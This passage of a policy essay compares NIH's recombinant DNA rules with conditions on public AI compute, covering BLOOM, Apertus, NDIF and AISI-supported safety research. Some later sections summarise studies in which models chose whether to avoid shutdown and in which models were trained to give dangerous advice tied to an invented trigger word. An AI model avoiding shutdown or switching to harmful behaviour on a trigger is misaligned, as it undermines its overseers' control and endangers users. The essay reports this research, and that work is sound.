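*Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, published in 1981 by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, gives the fullest account of how NIH enforced the rules. Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee of at least five people to review its recombinant DNA work. By 1981, a fifth of the members had to come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community. A national advisory committee at NIH handled the harder cases. It rejected one application after a member familiar with the species supplying the DNA pointed out that it could make a potent nerve poison, which the application had not mentioned.

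NIH could punish a violation by suspending or ending its funding for the offending project or for every project at the institution. An institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research also had to follow the Guidelines in the recombinant DNA work it financed in other ways. The condition therefore covered much more research than the conditions of a compute grant whose terms apply to one project on one machine.

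Other federal agencies had no obligation to follow NIH, but they adopted the Guidelines and wrote them into their own grants. Early on, the National Science Foundation approved an experiment with a type of yeast that NIH had not certified, arguing that an ambiguous passage in the Guidelines let it certify the yeast itself. NIH then rewrote the passage.

NIH had no such power over companies. In May 1979 its advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favour of making the rules compulsory for institutions without NIH funding. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, chose a voluntary scheme instead, which NIH added to the Guidelines in January 1980. A company could register its projects, have its own biosafety committee review them, and get NIH to certify new combinations of organisms. To protect trade secrets, it could ask in advance whether the government would have to release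 its documents to the public, and withdraw them if so.

A limit on culture volume gave companies a practical reason to approach NIH. The Guidelines prohibited experiments with more than 10 litres of culture unless NIH agreed that the DNA was well understood and free of harmful sequences. Ten litres is plenty for research but far too little for making a drug. Companies could legally have exceeded the limit without asking, but NIH's approval was valuable to them.

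Some of the advisers disliked approving companies' projects. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the committee was approving projects it had no authority over. The committee had also been reviewing industrial applications for more than a year before it had an expert in large-scale fermentation.

### How far companies complied

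According to three official accounts from the early 1980s, companies generally followed the Guidelines. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, reported that most industries had decided to comply. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of no evidence that any company had failed to. Talbot wrote that many companies had voluntarily submitted information on their work for approval, though as an NIH official he had some interest in the scheme's success. None of the three accounts states how many companies complied or how many could have.

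The absence of known violations is weak evidence of compliance, because monitoring was limited. From September 1980, a company's own committee decided whether its facilities met the standard. NIH's advisers could visit only to gather information, and NIH could not punish a company that broke the rules. Funded laboratories had only three known violations by early 1981, and the Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the low number reflected good behaviour or poor detection. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 saw sloppy procedures and thought that not knowing the rules was "almost chic" among the younger researchers.

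Delays at some companies are more convincing evidence that they followed the Guidelines. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that some pharmaceutical companies fell behind schedule because they had to build better containment facilities. A company that meant to ignore the Guidelines would not have needed to wait. However, the office had only a handful of such examples and called its information on the subject scanty.

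The Guidelines probably changed companies' behaviour less than the high rate of compliance suggests. The containment that NIH recommended for large-scale work resembled what drug companies already did to keep their products free of contamination, so these companies could comply with few changes.

Congress never made the Guidelines compulsory for everyone. The version in the Federal Register (1994), the US government's official journal, still had separate sections on compliance and voluntary compliance. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the Guidelines with a policy on all biohazards and reducing the paperwork for low-risk research.

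### Why companies followed rules they could ignore

Some local and state governments wrote the NIH Guidelines, which were a grant condition, into laws that companies had to obey. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to research at levels P3 and P4 at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the matter. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, and it heard more than 75 hours of testimony. It recommended letting the research continue under the Guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977. Berkeley passed an ordinance requiring private research to conform, and Talbot lists four more towns, along with New York State and Maryland, that made the Guidelines mandatory.

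Elsewhere, companies had reason to think that a national law was coming. In July 1976 two senators urged President Ford to explore every way of making all researchers follow the Guidelines. A committee of federal agencies then concluded that existing law could not cover all recombinant DNA research and recommended a new one. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977 and heard more than 100 witnesses. Two major bills got through committee, but no bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that companies complied partly to avoid legislation. It worried that companies that entered the field after a law had stopped seeming inevitable might take shortcuts. Johnson's account suggests that this had not happened on any noticeable scale by 1982, although six years is a short period to judge from.

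The risk of lawsuits also gave companies a reason to follow the NIH Guidelines, whether or not NIH inspected or punished anyone. If an engineered organism had escaped and hurt someone, a court would have had to decide whether the company had been careless, and no earlier case defined careful genetic engineering. The Office of Technology Assessment expected a court to look first to the Guidelines. A company that had broken them would almost certainly have been found negligent if the injured person could prove the organism came from that company. Following them would have helped a company's defense but would not have guaranteed a win.

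Reputation probably mattered too, but the evidence is indirect. Members of the advisory committee feared that the public would read their reviews as a "stamp of approval" for industrial projects. If they were right, this apparent approval had some commercial value, and a company could have gained it without much checking. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code later had the same weakness.

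Companies also hired scientists who had worked under the rules. Herbert Boyer, a university professor who had helped invent the recombinant DNA technique, co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. Such scientists plausibly brought their laboratory habits with them, but this is the least documented explanation for why companies followed the rules. The Office of Technology Assessment did not include it among companies' reasons, and the science writer's story suggests that some young researchers had few such habits.

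These motives had to outweigh only a small burden, which kept shrinking. By the end of 1980, scientists could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels, and about 97% needed no federal registration or review. In July 1981 NIH exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which researchers used in roughly four-fifths of experiments. It relaxed the rules because years of work had produced no known harm, and experts had come to agree that recombinant DNA could not turn this strain into a dangerous one. We therefore can't tell from this case whether companies would have kept following the rules if they had become more burdensome.

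NIH's funding power mainly produced a detailed standard and a large group of laboratories that used it. Towns, courts and members of Congress then gave companies reasons to adopt the same standard. Without that pressure, the Guidelines might well have stayed a rule for universities.

### The gap in American pathogen rules

American policy on dangerous pathogen research also works through federal funding, and the government has not been willing to rely on voluntary compliance. A policy issued in 2024 would have combined oversight of research that could be misused with oversight of experiments that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Funded institutions had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed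 an executive order to revise or replace the policy.

The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal money. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In the dangerous kind, these might include spreading more easily or evading a vaccine.) If officials lacked the necessary legal powers, they were to draft a legislative proposal by the same deadline, at the start of November 2025.

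The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires independent review of proposals that come close to it. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute. The policy leaves privately funded work to a group of agencies that will "explore" further action, more than eight months after the strategy was due.

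| Who does the research | Duty under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Anyone using federal money | No dangerous gain-of-function research, and outside review of borderline projects |
| A funded institution using private money | Identify borderline and dangerous work and report it to its main federal funder each year |
| An institution with no federal funding | None, though the government "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight |

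A funded institution that breaks the terms can lose its current grants and its eligibility for new ones for up to five years. An unfunded institution that ignores the encouragement to comply may become less eligible for federal money in future, but this does not matter to a company that never intends to apply. The old recombinant DNA rules required privately financed projects at funded universities to meet the same standard as other projects there, while the 2026 policy mostly calls for a report on them. The executive order also calls for grant terms in which recipients certify that they do not run or fund certain dangerous research, but the wording is ambiguous and may cover only work abroad.

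The policy reveals a gap in the law, but that doesn't mean private laboratories are doing the banned experiments. Recombinant DNA research had the same gap, though a company has less reason to follow this policy voluntarily. The 1976 rules usually let a biologist continue with better equipment, whereas following a ban means abandoning the project. Researchers are also unlikely to follow a rule voluntarily if they think it is harmful, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology considers the banned categories so broad that they will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

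Another policy under the same executive order has a better chance of reaching buyers without federal funding, because it works through suppliers of synthetic DNA. Laboratories can order this DNA by post, and the government wants sellers to check that nobody is ordering parts of a dangerous pathogen. The policy was issued in November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. From then, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy only from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and report suspicious requests.

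A supplier with both public and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that nothing requires suppliers to screen all their customers. Its publisher, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the requirement to the whole market. Major American DNA suppliers have endorsed legislation that would do so, and those that already pay for screening would gain if their competitors had to pay for it too.

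For public compute, the equivalent would be a condition on the cloud companies that sell chip time to the state. A government could refuse to buy from a provider that did not check what its largest customers were training. That might reach developers who never applied for a grant, if they rented from the same provider, but it would miss any developer that owned its chips.

### What spillover needs, and whether AI has it

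| What helped with recombinant DNA | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A detailed standard that others could copy | Missing from the published terms of public compute |
| One scientific community | Partly present |
| A credible threat of law | Present, and in some places already law |
| Cheap compliance | Depends on the condition |
| Funded laboratories at the forefront | Missing |

The last of these is the hardest to recreate. NIH funded most of the research that its Guidelines affected, so a new company drew on methods, bacterial strains and staff from laboratories that already followed the Guidelines. In AI, universities mostly depend on companies. Companies make most of the notable models, and university researchers in the American pilot often used models that companies had donated. Methods for testing the most capable models are therefore more likely to start in companies and spread to universities.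 A safety routine that a university group devises for a small model may also be of little use to a company whose model can do things the small one can't.

AI researchers also share a community to some extent, since many at companies trained at universities and people move between employers. But biologists had publicly agreed on the need for precautions before much commercial work existed, whereas frontier AI developers already compete for enormous revenues and keep many of their methods secret. A researcher who moves from a funded laboratory to a company can also bring only the safety habits that the laboratory required or taught, and the terms of most compute grants do little to encourage such habits.

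The legal threat is stronger than it was for genetic engineering, because the bills that biotechnology companies faced never passed, while the EU's AI Act and California's law already impose duties on the developers of the largest models. These developers now look to the statutes and have little need to consult the terms of a compute grant, so the grant's conditions are less likely to spread to them. Grant conditions could still matter for dangers that the statutes leave out. Local law might be less help than it was in the 1970s, because the draft package in the US House would override many state AI laws.

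The cost of compliance depends on what the state asks for. A frontier developer could adopt a modest testing routine at little cost relative to its training budget, and it may already do something similar. An open-weights condition would cost it far more. Safety rules might also become more expensive to follow over time. NIH was able to relax its rules because the danger turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared, but a funder that takes AI risk seriously would probably tighten its conditions as models became more capable. A company that had voluntarily followed the early conditions might then stop.

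The lack of a standard is the easiest problem for a government to fix. The ethics criteria in the British calls and the unspecified audits in the American bill would give a town council or a judge little to copy. A public compute programme could publish graded levels, as NIH did, that state what testing and security a model needs before its developer trains, shares or releases it. Recipients would have to follow them, and over a few years their experience would show which requirements were workable.

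Liability could then extend the standard to companies, even though the funded laboratories have less advanced technology. A court deciding whether an AI developer had been careless would need a standard of proper care, and could use the government's but would not have to. The Office of Technology Assessment expected courts to consider industry codes and customary practice too, and an AI company would point to its own safety policies. But the Office also noted that courts have sometimes found a whole industry's customs inadequate, as one did in a 1932 case about tugboats. If small laboratories had a record of meeting a demanding public standard, it would be easier to convince a court that industry custom was inadequate in a case against a much richer company.

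## Safety research and open models produced on public machines

Like the publicly funded biologists of the 1970s, users of public compute have produced methods that others can adopt, along with models and licences. If frontier developers or regulators use these, a condition on public compute could affect companies that never applied for the compute. But the condition explains the spread of a practice only if the funder asked for that practice, because one that researchers chose themselves would have spread anyway. There must also be evidence that outsiders took the practice from these users, since organisations can arrive at similar rules or methods independently.

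### BLOOM and its licence

The licence for BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, has spread more visibly than any other practice from a public AI machine. An international group of researchers called BigScience released the model in 2022. The project started after GENCI, the French agency that provides supercomputing for research, awarded it time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, *BLOOM*, 2022). Over 1,200 people registered to take part. Training took about 1.1 million GPU hours, slightly more than the largest grant from Britain's Sovereign AI fund.

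BLOOM's licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, but it bans 13 kinds of use, such as spreading information the user knows to be false or predicting whether a person will commit a crime. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must impose the same bans. BigScience based the list on its own ethical charter and its account of what the model could not do reliably. So the recipients of the public compute chose the restrictions themselves, and GENCI is not known to have asked for them.

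There is good evidence that others copied BLOOM's licence. The RAIL (Responsible AI License) Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* reports that the licence of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator released in 2022, was adapted from BLOOM's. BigScience then published a general version for any kind of model. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) both counted the models under RAIL licences on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

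| Date | Models under RAIL licences | Share of all licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | About 78,000 | 12% |

The last count is an estimate based on the published share, and it seems to use a broader definition that includes licences such as Meta's. Even so, the share halved in little more than a year because the number of models with ordinary open-source licences grew faster.

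The table also overstates how many developers made a decision about responsible use. Image generators were the most common type of model under these licences, and many were modified versions of Stable Diffusion, so their developers had to keep its restrictions. RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads in January 2024, behind three families of licence without such restrictions. Some of the people who compiled these figures had also helped write the licences, but anyone can check the figures on Hugging Face.

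BLOOM's influence on the largest companies is harder to establish. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and several DeepSeek models all came with rules on use. McDuff and colleagues found that the licences for BLOOM, Llama and Gemma all ban harassment in similar terms, but this shows little more than a resemblance, since any company lawyer drafting such a list would probably include harassment. The idea of a licence that restricts behaviour also dates from 2018, and Meta released its OPT-175B model under its own restrictive licence at about the same time as BLOOM. DeepSeek has since moved away from use restrictions, releasing its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has none.

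Governments know about the licences but have not made them compulsory. PEReN, a French state centre that advises on digital regulation, prefers models that are very open but have a "license which does not allow unethical usage". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0* in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which shows that officials know about the licence but not that they use it.

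Nobody knows how much harm the licences prevent. The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to whoever released the model, and McDuff and colleagues conclude that tools for detecting violations are "severely lacking". A user who downloads a model and runs it privately can ignore the licence with little risk. The restrictions may deter a company that worries about lawsuits but will do little to stop a determined criminal.

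### Apertus and Prelude 9B

Two later models from public machines came with much fuller accounts of how they were made than BLOOM's successors in industry did. Apertus, first released in September 2025, comes from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer. Prelude 9B, released in 2026, is the first model from OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that the EU helps to fund.

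| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B | Prelude 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public machine | Jean Zay, France | Alps, Switzerland | Leonardo, Italy |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion | 9 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion | About 10 trillion |
| Estimated training operations | 3.9 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| Share of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold | 4% | 63% | 5% |
| Licence | Restricts use | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

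The estimates use the rule of six operations per parameter per token. By these estimates, a public machine can train a model not far below the EU's threshold if its owners give one project enough time. Apertus was trained on up to 4,096 chips at once.

Like BLOOM, the two newer projects used public chips and had public-spirited aims, but neither kept BLOOM's restrictions on use. Their developers released the models under Apache 2.0, which has no such restrictions.

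The Apertus and OpenEuroLLM teams both emphasised transparency. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Apertus* that the developers of most "open" models release only the weights, and often reveal little about the training text beyond its length. The Apertus team released its training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts that rebuild its data set. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* announcement offers similar material, including training logs, although the consortium was still preparing the data for the last phase of training.

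The Apertus team also tried to respect web publishers' wishes by removing text from any site that, by January 2025, had used a robots.txt file to tell automated programs to stay away. The team removed this text even if somebody had collected it years earlier, when the site still allowed it. To keep the model from copying its training text, the team left some tokens out of the calculation that teaches it to predict the next token, so it never learned a passage as an unbroken sequence. In tests, this prevented word-for-word copying even of passages the model had been trained on 128 times.

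The Apertus and OpenEuroLLM teams already meant to be open, so it makes little sense to ask whether a funder's condition caused this openness. The organisation that runs Alps helped to build Apertus, so more or less the same people were on both sides of any agreement. OpenEuroLLM exists to produce transparent European models.

A year after its release, people had downloaded Apertus four million times, and the project knew of at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred modified versions, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a version for South-East Asian languages and said it chose Apertus partly because researchers can see exactly what data went into it. CSCS (2026) also describes a Basel news site that uses the model to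 search years of parliamentary transcripts. These documented adopters are public bodies, researchers and small companies.

No frontier developer is known to have followed the example of Apertus or Prelude. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights, code and data of their main models private. Meta and Alibaba have published weights without the full training data. Nvidia publishes large training data sets, but it began before Apertus existed. It earns most of its money from chips, so it loses little revenue by releasing data. Prelude is newer than Apertus, so other developers have had less time to copy it.

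Most of the documented borrowing is by public projects from companies. Prelude closely follows the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3, and its training text includes Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. The Apertus team built its training software on Nvidia's. Public projects have good reason to reuse what works, but with recombinant DNA, practices spread from publicly funded research to companies.

Performance is probably one reason frontier developers have not copied Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that being truly open-source means giving up some data, which makes a model less capable. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, thought the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The leading companies also had far more computing power and money, so the data rules can't explain the whole gap, but a developer that sells access to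 its models would still see the gap as a warning.

Apertus could be more useful to regulators than to competitors. Its developers designed it to meet the data provisions of the EU's AI Act and published enough for others to check whether it does. If a company told a regulator that honouring opt-outs after the fact was technically impossible, Apertus would be strong evidence against that claim. No regulator is known to have used it this way yet.

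### Looking inside models on shared machines

Publishing a model's weights helps safety researchers only if they can afford to run the model. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) tries to solve this problem for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The National Science Foundation funded NDIF with a $9 million grant to Northeastern University in 2024.

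*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how NDIF keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary laptop, and the NNsight software turns it into a list of steps called an intervention graph. NDIF carries out these steps as the model runs and returns only the results the researcher asked for. Many people can use the same copy of a model at once without interfering with one another. In one example, a few lines of code set three of the model's neurons to a high value. This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, so that it might complete a sentence about truth with "lie".

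Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that most researchers studied models far weaker than the best ones available. About 61% of the papers since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Better open-weight models existed by then, so the team suspects that cost and engineering were part of the obstacle. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory to run, so it has to be spread over many chips.

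NDIF can host a very large open model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but hosting GPT or Claude would require their owners to provide the weights. In principle, a frontier developer could run the same kind of service on its own machines, letting outsiders experiment on a model's internals without downloading it. None is known to have offered this to the public. NSF could require NDIF's users to share their results, but its grant gives it no power over companies whose models NDIF doesn't host.

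### The AI Security Institute's compute

The British government itself uses public compute. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and funds safety research, reports a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the national supercomputing programme. The £1.5 billion is the value of all these machines, so it doesn't measure how much the Institute uses them.

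AISI can pass this access on, as it did for Geodesic Research, a small organisation that studies how a model's training affects its behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) credit AISI's grant of time on Isambard-AI with making their study possible. The team included researchers from Geodesic, AISI and OpenAI. This is the clearest link so far between British public compute and a frontier developer, but it shows only that somebody at OpenAI knows the work well. The paper does not report that OpenAI has used the method in its products.

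Without such help, safety researchers have to compete with everyone else. The priority areas in UKRI's largest recent call, the open access *AIRR Compute Opportunity*, include materials science, nuclear fusion and medical research but not AI safety. A safety project might still fit under the broader heading of AI-driven research, but the applicants would have to argue that it does.

The Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) main grant programme for outside researchers, has mostly relied on private computing. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In 2025 the programme made grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI offers recipients credits for cloud computing and commercial models. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) puts the compute at £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. At $2 per GPU hour,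 the credits would buy about 3 million hours, though Amazon's list prices may well be higher.

Amazon and Anthropic are partners in the Alignment Project. As in the American pilot, large companies here support research by others. Their involvement could help findings spread, because a partner is more likely to read the results, but the programme's published terms do not oblige any company to act on them.

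### The argument that findings transfer

Safety research on open models could help even if no frontier developer ever accepted a condition. Most large language models are trained in broadly the same way, first to predict the next token in a huge amount of text and then to behave as a helpful assistant. A method that changes the behaviour of a small model might also work on a large one. Because the models are open, outsiders can repeat the experiment and look for mistakes.

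*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), another Geodesic study with a co-author from AISI, is a good example of what a company might want to copy. It tested whether models misbehave partly because their training text is full of stories about AI misbehaving. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text and varied only the material about AI. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it.

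The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from the training text reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, in scenarios that the invented documents did not cover.

Several details make the method attractive to a frontier developer. The benefits lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When both models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the improved model chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The method lowered average performance on tests of ability by at most four percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit, so a company could try the method on a model it had nearly finished.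 Tice and colleagues recommend that developers do so.

But choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over days of real work. A model might pick the good answer because it was trained on many documents in which an AI picks that answer, and still take shortcuts when a task is difficult. The experiment is convincing evidence that training text affects which written option a model chooses, but weaker evidence about how a frontier system would act with access to a company's computers.

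### What happened at other sizes

O'Brien and colleagues tested a related idea on models of more than one size. Training data often mixes good lessons with bad ones, and developers can't always separate them. The team invented a word and gave a model documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave when this word appears in their instructions, but not otherwise. They then trained the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, always with the word in its instructions. They hoped the model would associate the bad behaviour with the word and behave normally without it.

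This partly worked with a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. In tests without the word, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a similar model that had not been given the documents. Other kinds of misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%. The model still picked up harmless habits from the same training, such as answering in German.

The results did not hold up reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Instructions that resembled the training ones could also bring back the bad behaviour, even without the special word. Telling the model during the harmful training that it is supposed to give bad advice, an existing technique, worked better overall and requires no extra documents.

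This counts against the simple version of the transfer argument. A method that can fail in a model about four times larger, built by the same company, may also fail in a frontier model with a different design and a secret training process. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the method is sensitive to the exact training setup, so it might work at other sizes after more adjustment, but a frontier developer would have to make those adjustments itself.

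The failure was also a useful result that a university group with a few chips could not have found. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) report in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* that academics with access to computing typically had between one and eight GPUs, and that companies' models were often over 50 times larger than academic ones. Public compute lets researchers find where a method fails before a company relies on it.

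### The gap in capability and access

Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models. A model too weak to carry out a long project, for example, can't hide a plan during one. For studying these dangers, a better open model would help more than more experiments on a poor one. The best open models come from companies, and Apertus remains well behind those of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, told CSCS that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A safety researcher with time on a public machine may therefore do better to study a company's open-weight model than one the state paid to train.

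AISI has a partial solution, because companies give it access to leading models before release. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, points out that AISI can't compel a company to disclose information, change a model or delay its release. If a company refuses early access, AISI may have no model on which to run a test it developed with public chips, and nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public about the refusal.

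Methods like those of Tice and O'Brien need even more cooperation, because they require changing how the company trains its model. Talking to a finished system won't show whether different training text would have made it safer. Only the developer can run that experiment, and it may never publish the results.

This secrecy also makes adoption hard to measure. A frontier developer could read Tice and colleagues' paper and add similar documents to its training text without telling anyone. There is no public evidence that one has done so, but companies rarely describe their training data, so this is only weak evidence that none has. Companies may also have tried the idea first. *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay in favour of public compute, observed that the top laboratories had already tried most of the ideas academics were trying, often on a larger scale.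 Publishing a result would still help regulators, smaller developers and the public, who otherwise have to take a company's word for it.

Researchers also carry findings to new employers. Klyman and colleagues report that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, so some students who learn to test models on a public supercomputer will probably take that skill to a frontier developer, whether or not the compute came with conditions.

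### Whether conditions slow the wrong people

One objection to conditions on public compute is adverse selection. The researchers most likely to produce useful safety knowledge need public machines, so every form and review slows them down, while frontier developers are unaffected because they never applied. A government could therefore reduce safety research without making any dangerous model safer.

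How much time a researcher loses by not applying for public compute depends on the experiment. Each training run in Tice and colleagues' study took about 20,000 GPU hours. On eight chips, the most that academics typically had, one run would take about three and a half months, and four runs would take nearly 14 months. On 512 borrowed chips, all four would take about a week. Even if the application took two months, the researcher would finish almost a year sooner.

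A pilot study of 1,000 GPU hours would take five days on eight chips and six weeks on one, so a researcher would have little reason to wait two months for approval. Slow reviews do little to discourage the largest experiments, but they keep people from using public machines to try out an idea quickly, which is how many good projects begin. Britain has dealt with this fairly well by keeping its small awards simple. UKRI makes the chips for a Gateway project available as soon as it approves the application.

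The content of a condition can be more harmful than the delay. If a state required every model trained on its machines to pass a safety test, it could stop research on how to fix unsafe models. Prelude 9B would probably fail, because its developers have not yet taught it to refuse harmful requests. They warn people not to use it as a chatbot and offer it as a starting point for further research. O'Brien and colleagues trained models to give dangerous advice so they could study a possible fix, and those models would fail too.

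An open-weights condition creates a similar problem. Safety researchers usually want to publish, and Tice and colleagues shared their models and data without apparent reluctance. But a team studying whether a model can help someone make a weapon might produce a model it should not release. A sensible openness rule would let the team keep that model private while publishing its methods and general findings.

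Defenders of light conditions, like the current European and British ones, usually reply that these add almost no burden, because researchers would usually have written up their results anyway. Universities also cause some of the delay, and Klyman and colleagues urge them to become less bureaucratic. University reviews would remain even if a ministry dropped all its conditions.

Light conditions rarely change what anyone does. A duty to publish adds little if researchers were going to publish anyway, and it does not explain BLOOM's list of banned uses or Apertus's respect for opt-outs. A state that wants more in return for its chips could ask safety researchers for information that companies would find useful but academics have little reason to collect. For example, it could ask them to repeat a promising result on a model several times larger and report what happened, including any failure.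 That would use many GPU hours but little of the researchers' time, and the state already owns the machines.
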